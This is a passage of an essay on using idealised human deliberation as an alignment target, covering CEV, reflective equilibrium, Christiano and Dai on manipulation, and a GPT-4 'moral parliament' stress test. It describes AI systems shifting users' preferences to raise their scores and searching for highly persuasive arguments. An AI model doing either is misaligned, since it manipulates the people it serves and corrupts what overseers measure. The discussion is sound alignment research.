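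The method works only if the model removes the right information. A person's age might be irrelevant to whether they deserve a loan but relevant to whether they can live alone. A copy also can't detect information that everyone has left out. If the sister passes on her brother's one-sided account, it will mislead the copy as much as the original.

A higher standard for resistance to manipulation is also dangerous if it covers nothing else. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point in the title of their article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A model that advised against every action would be unaffected by order, labels and flattery, but it would be useless. In Tennant and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 was the least affected by users' opinions but also the least responsive to relevant facts.

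The standard for AI systems should therefore depend on the kind of influence. Nobody has a good reason to want advice that changes with the order of two messages or the label on an option, so developers should try to eliminate such effects, however large they are in people. Expert opinions and users' wishes sometimes deserve weight. For these, a nurse who follows ordinary orders but questions an overdose is a more useful guide than the average person or a machine that nobody can persuade.

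## Human deliberation as a target for AI systems

A hospital can use its nurses as a benchmark because almost everyone agrees that a nurse should refuse to give an overdose. People agree much less about abortion, eating meat or how much to give to charity, but the developer of a general AI system still has to decide what the system should aim at in such cases. Several writers have proposed a target that people might accept despite their disagreements, which is what they would conclude after good deliberation, regardless of what they think now.

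Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, sort possible targets by how a developer would specify them. Some are psychological, such as what people want, some are the output of a procedure, such as a referendum, and some are stated in moral terms, such as benefiting all sentient beings. What people would want if they reasoned well is both a psychological target and a procedural one. It is attractive because it allows that people today may be wrong, but it also lets anyone who can steer the deliberation steer the system.

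### Three versions of the idea

The oldest version is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a work of political philosophy. A person starts with the moral judgments they are most confident in, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises the judgments or the principles when they conflict. They reach equilibrium when nothing is left to revise. For example, a man might think it would be wrong to let a child drown to save his expensive suit, but fine to buy such a suit when the money could save a distant child. If he can find no moral difference between the two cases, he has to give up one of these views, but the method does not determine which.

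Reflective equilibrium is an ideal fit between a person's judgments and principles, but actual people do the deliberating, which makes some order effects more worrying. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, philosophers seemed to fit their principles to their verdicts. Each could have ended up with consistent views, and consistency alone would not have revealed that the order of the cases had influenced them. That effect did not replicate, and months of reflection might have removed it anyway, but the method has no step that would detect it.

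A much more ambitious proposal comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. An AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky explains each condition with an example:

- **More knowledge:** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so if Fred knew the facts he would ask for B.
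- **Faster thought:** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would find a simpler method and prefer it.
- **Better character:** Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI should not count it as something he wants.
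- **Growing up together:** The AI would model people talking to and influencing each other, because nobody develops their values alone in a padded cell.

Fred's explanation for wanting to kill Steve is a post-hoc rationalization, and the AI would discover this by inspecting his mind. Psychologists can't inspect people's minds this way, so they still disagree about why people condemn Julie and Mark.

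The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree, and it would leave other questions open. Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if vastly more advanced versions of ourselves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand today, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake but a poor reason to make people eat it now. However, he came to regard these rules as optional because the process is only a starting point, and it could be replaced or shut down if humanity's improved wishes favored that.

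Under this proposal, the AI predicts what better-informed versions of everyone alive would conclude, so nobody has to deliberate. Yudkowsky sees the danger of people using the same idea on each other. He thinks a helpful friend should not go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering. The brother in the care home example could easily tell his sister that she would want their father in a home if she were thinking clearly.

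Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has proposed two kinds of idealised deliberation. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal precisely by describing a process that would find it. Hypothetical people would deliberate for an extremely long time in a simulated environment, and their conclusions would define the AI's goal. *Indirect decision theory* puts the basic idea in a formula, where *U*(*w*) is the value of a possible world *w*:

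*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection

No computer could run the whole process, so the AI would have to reason about its likely result. This was the first precise goal Christiano knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. In later work he has favoured leaving the deliberation to actual people. AI systems would keep them safe and in control, and would not need to predict their decisions. This version idealises the conditions in which people deliberate, but not the people themselves.

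### Choosing the ideal process

All these proposals need someone to say what counts as good deliberation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this problem for the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value. He considers three ways to choose the process.

One way to choose a process of deliberation is to look for the one that is best regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Giving people all the relevant information seems a good start, but information does not settle how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition. Another way is to use the process the person already favours, but people are often undecided about how to make up their minds, and they can also be wrong about it. A third is to use the process they would favour after ideal reflection. This is circular, like telling a group that cannot agree on a voting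 system to choose one by voting under the best system.

Asking whether people approve of the process afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who has been brainwashed may sincerely endorse the brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. She would say yes after reading it, but she is worried that the novel would turn her into an egoist who approves of the change.

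This example is hard to reconcile with any definition of manipulation. If moral truths exist independently of what people value, one can say that the novel manipulates its readers if egoism is false. On the view Carlsmith is examining, no such truths exist. Defining manipulation as influence other than by good reasons then depends on which reasons the ideal process would accept, and the choice of process is itself in dispute.

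The choice of process would matter much less if all sensible processes led to roughly the same conclusions, which Carlsmith thinks is possible. Some results suggest they would, such as the deliberative polls in which Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. But those participants discussed a few policies using the same briefing materials. No experiment can show where people would end up after a thousand years of reflection, or whether their conclusions would depend on which books they read first.

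### Human safety problems

A developer who settled on a process would still need people who could carry it out reliably. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues that people have safety problems much like those of AI systems. An AI system trained on one kind of input can behave badly on unfamiliar inputs, and an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of either problem.

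Our moral intuitions developed in a world where, for example, nobody could copy their own mind. If a person could run a thousand copies of herself, it is hard to say whether each copy should get a vote, or whether deleting one would be murder. People might give confident answers that depend on trivial details of the question. Dai doubts that an AI should treat such answers as someone's real values and try to satisfy them. An extremely persuasive but wrong argument would be the equivalent of an attacker's input.

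Idealised deliberation could make the first problem worse. Someone who has been given vast knowledge or has reflected in a simulation for centuries would be in a situation no human has ever faced. The changes meant to improve their judgment may take them outside the conditions in which it works.

One reply is that people can also reason explicitly, and may notice when an intuition has misled them. This is close to Millière's view, and history gives it some support, since explicit reasoning has worked well in physics and mathematics, far from anything our ancestors encountered. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons their way to what they already wanted to believe. He thinks these checks often protect people from manipulation by other people, but doubts that they would withstand a much more powerful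 search for weaknesses.

### Selecting the best of many arguments

Searching through many arguments can turn up a very persuasive one even if most of them are useless. Suppose a campaigner has 100 arguments for a policy, and their effects on public approval are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Any one argument has only a 2.3% chance of raising approval by more than 10 points, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90%. The best of the 100 would be expected to raise approval by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 points.

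| Number of arguments | Expected effect of the best one (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 |

An opponent with 100 similar arguments could choose the one that lowers approval most. The swing between the two campaigns would be about 25 points, even though a researcher who averaged the effects of all the arguments would find no effect. Weak average effects therefore do not show that people are safe from someone who can choose which arguments they hear.

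The campaigner also has to find out which argument is best. If he tests each on a separate group of 100 people, about half of whom approve of the policy, chance will shift each result by about 5 points. The winning argument will appear to raise approval by about 18 points but will really raise it by about 9. With larger groups, the winner's real effect would be closer to 12.5 points. Testing 100 arguments on 1,000 people each would be expensive for most campaigns, but much less so for a company whose chatbot already talks to millions of people.

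The calculation also assumes that the arguments' effects are independent and normally distributed, which may not be true. Many arguments for a policy make the same point in different words, so 100 of them may offer far fewer than 100 independent chances of finding a persuasive one. The benefit of searching also grows slowly. In the table, going from 100 arguments to 10,000 adds less than 7 points. But searching would help more if a few arguments had much larger effects than a normal distribution predicts.

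The most persuasive of the 100 arguments may persuade people because it is a good argument, so choosing it isn't necessarily manipulation. In that case, a robust listener should change her mind. The danger is arguments that persuade for other reasons, which a campaigner who looks only at approval ratings has no reason to avoid.

### Telling deliberation from manipulation

A listener hears the chosen argument but not the other 99. Dai and Christiano have discussed whether the listener's own AI could protect her. Dai imagines an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for years, until Christiano adopts some ideology and starts to spread it. Each message would look like part of a normal conversation about right and wrong.

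Christiano answers that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If the defender's AI is as capable as the attacker's, it can predict the message's effect. He distinguishes the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation (*X*), the one she actually reaches (*X*′), and her AI's best estimate of *X* (*X*″). A manipulative message changes *X*′. But if her AI has all the attacker's information, it can predict that change and discount it, so the attacker cannot push *X*″ in a chosen direction. In the care home example, the sister's AI might detect that her brother's messages would make almost anyone favour a home, and give less weight to her new opinion.

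Dai replies that the attack might rest on a philosophical mistake that neither the person nor her AI can detect. To find it, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning lead to true conclusions in philosophy, and nobody has worked that out. Christiano partly agrees. He accepts that the defender can see that a message favours a conclusion, but may not be able to tell whether it does so because the conclusion is right or because the attacker picked that message from many others. He expects the defender to notice after a while that the errors all favour the same conclusion. But good arguments for a true conclusion also all favour the same conclusion, so the defender would still need to find what is wrong with at least some of the messages.

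A filter could instead block anything a person's friends would not normally say. Dai points out that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a filter might treat this as a sign of manipulation. Moral progress would then depend on which arguments the filters allowed. A filter trained on respectable opinion in 1750 would probably have flagged many arguments against slavery.

Christiano's simple case also assumes that *X* exists and that an AI can estimate it. He acknowledges that nobody has defined the ideal process. Without a definition, even a very capable AI could predict how a message changes the sister's opinion but not measure how far the new opinion is from the one she ought to reach.

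### Changing the values a system is meant to serve

The attacker could be an AI system. Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that methods that assume people's preferences stay fixed can reward an AI system for changing them. Suppose a family uses a system that scores well when the sister is satisfied with her father's care. The system could raise its score by finding him a better carer or by gradually persuading her to expect less.

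Judging an AI system by what a user wants at the end of an interaction would reward it for persuading her to want whatever is easiest to provide. Judging it by what she wanted at the start would remove this incentive, but the system would then ignore her if she learned something important and changed her mind. Judging it by what she would want after ideal reflection sounds better than either, but the system would have to predict the result of that reflection, and she would have no way to check the prediction.

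Manipulation can also affect a whole society. Baum explains that anyone who combines people's values into a target for an AI system must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to add them up. A designer can abuse each decision by leaving out rivals, asking loaded questions or drawing group boundaries that favour one side, as politicians do with electoral districts. In his most extreme example, someone kills everyone who holds opposing values, and a system that follows the values of living people then adopts the killer's values.

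Idealisation would undo some of these tricks, since someone who answered a loaded question might answer differently after reflection. But Yudkowsky's process starts with the wishes of people now alive, so reflection cannot restore the views of people who are dead.

Baum uses "manipulation" more broadly than most philosophers, for any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the person acting prefers. This can include teaching ethics, which he thinks society should encourage. Designers therefore need a standard to separate good influences from bad ones. They cannot get this standard from society's combined values, because the standard helps determine what those values are.

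### Replies to the objections

One reply is that designers can correct the faults they know about. They could show people cases in both orders, describe outcomes both as lives saved and as lives lost, and treat a question as unsettled if the answers differ. If a developer found 60% approval after one push and 40% after another, the system could leave the decision open, as Yudkowsky's proposal would, instead of choosing between the figures. But this works only for influences that someone has thought to test, and a system searching for ways to persuade people may find others.

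Groups and institutions can also reason better than individuals. Courts, for instance, hear both sides and keep some kinds of misleading evidence from the jury. The studies of group discussion suggest that how well a group reasons depends heavily on who takes part and who controls the information. Someone would therefore have to write rules about both for a target based on group deliberation.

A more optimistic reply is that people uncovered these biases by reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not expect philosophers to be so susceptible to order effects, but they ran the experiments and accepted the results. People who could not respond to good reasons would not have discovered this. Few people discovered the biases by reflecting alone, however. Researchers needed hundreds of participants, random assignment and critics who questioned the results. They also needed to agree that order was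 irrelevant, which is much easier than agreeing on whether eating meat is wrong. The reply therefore supports a slow, public kind of deliberation, mainly on questions where people can recognise an error.

Any alternative to human deliberation as a target also has to come from someone's judgment. A developer who tells an AI to benefit all sentient beings has decided that animals count, and may have been influenced in reaching that decision. Yudkowsky objects similarly to writing a short list of moral principles into an AI, because the programmers might choose the wrong ones and leave no way to correct them. He admits that his own proposal only partly avoids this problem, since the programmers choose where the process starts and different starting points might lead to different results. Every target is therefore vulnerable to manipulation, though some depend on more human judgments, or on judgments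 that are easier to distort.

### Protecting the conditions of deliberation

Christiano later proposed a way to protect deliberation from competitive pressure. People who are competing for money or power may adopt whatever views help them win, or be swayed by their rivals' persuasion tools. He would have AI systems compete on people's behalf while people work out what they want at their own pace.

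Critics worry that people shielded from competition would settle permanently into bad ideas that competition would have exposed. In a discussion of *decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant replies that there is little evidence that such backsliding would be widespread. There is also little evidence against it, since no society has been free of competition for long.

Using human deliberation as a target for AI systems relies almost entirely on human judgment, because people reach all the moral conclusions themselves. Someone also has to decide which influences to keep out of the deliberation. Threats and lies are easy to classify, but a brilliant speech by a political opponent could be manipulation or the kind of argument that deliberation needs.

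### Richer models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the problem starts with how developers represent what people care about. A list of preferences records that someone chose work over their family, but not whether they did so out of ambition or under pressure from others. Written principles contain words such as "helpful" but don't specify how to apply them when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The paper proposes "thick" models of value, which would also record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values.

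In one existing method, a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. Participants consider how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A participant might first say that ChatGPT should tell her not to have one because of the Bible, then, after further questions, say that it should look for ways to connect her choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another. These judgments form a "moral graph", from which an algorithm picks the values that people consider wisest in that situation.

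In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win, which is impressive for such a divisive subject. But people can be influenced by a process they consider fair. The interviewer that helps them move beyond a slogan could also steer them towards values it favours. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning participants to interviewers with different instructions and checking whether the resulting graphs agree.

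Thick models might make some manipulation easier to spot. If the sister has said that her father's independence matters to her, a system could detect that a proposed home would take it away and ask whether she has changed her mind. But the method still relies on people to say what matters to them and which values are wiser. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

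### A parliament of moral views

Dale and Saad worry that an argument might persuade a powerful AI to abandon its values. They focus on evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which we have no good reason to trust a value if it evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. They compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you should no longer trust it.

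One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks and allow it to act only when most or all of them agree. In a simple version, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian (who judges actions by their consequences), a deontologist (who judges them by duties), and a defender of common-sense morality. All three receive fabricated evidence that people believe early death is bad only because of evolution. They then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The person does not exist, but the systems are not told this. The parliament passes the test if at least one of them votes no.

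If an argument had an independent 10% chance of misleading each of the parliament's three members, it would mislead all three only 0.1% of the time. But copies of the same model probably share many weaknesses, and an attacker could search for an argument that exploits them. Dale and Saad suggest finding such arguments first, by training another system to mislead the parliament, and then correcting the failures it finds.

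A parliament that needs wide agreement resists bad changes but can also block good ones. Dale and Saad accept this because they think a mistaken action could be catastrophic, while a mistaken delay usually leaves time to correct it. They acknowledge that in some settings, such as motorway driving, a delay doesn't leave that time.

People would still choose which views the parliament represents and how much agreement to require, and they could keep a veto. They would also have to recognise when the parliament gives a wrong answer. The budget test works because nobody needs a theory of ideal reflection to know that the parliament should vote no. It would be much harder to tell whether the parliament was right about letting a person run a thousand copies of herself.

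### Limited aims

A developer could also avoid giving an AI system a complete set of values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two goals. The first is an AI with values so good that people could let it shape the whole future without ever correcting it. The second is an AI that follows instructions safely and refuses opportunities to deceive people or seize power. Carlsmith, who joined the AI company Anthropic shortly after writing the paper, thinks developers should aim for the second.

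The first kind of AI would need almost exactly the right values, because a very powerful system that pursued even slightly wrong values as hard as possible could cause a disaster. The second kind leaves more room for error. Carlsmith compares it to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI might have strange motives and still refuse to do anything dangerous in the situations it actually encounters.

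Carlsmith does not claim that this would be easy or safe. A system with some long-term goals of its own might find a harmful action that its rules don't quite forbid. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to turn down chances to take power.

Giving AI systems limited aims does not require a theory of ideal reflection, but people still have to decide which actions to forbid and what to ask for. They decide what to ask for every day, often in a hurry and with incomplete information. If the brother has shown his sister only half of the doctor's assessment and she asks the system to book a place in the home, a system that safely follows instructions may simply book it.
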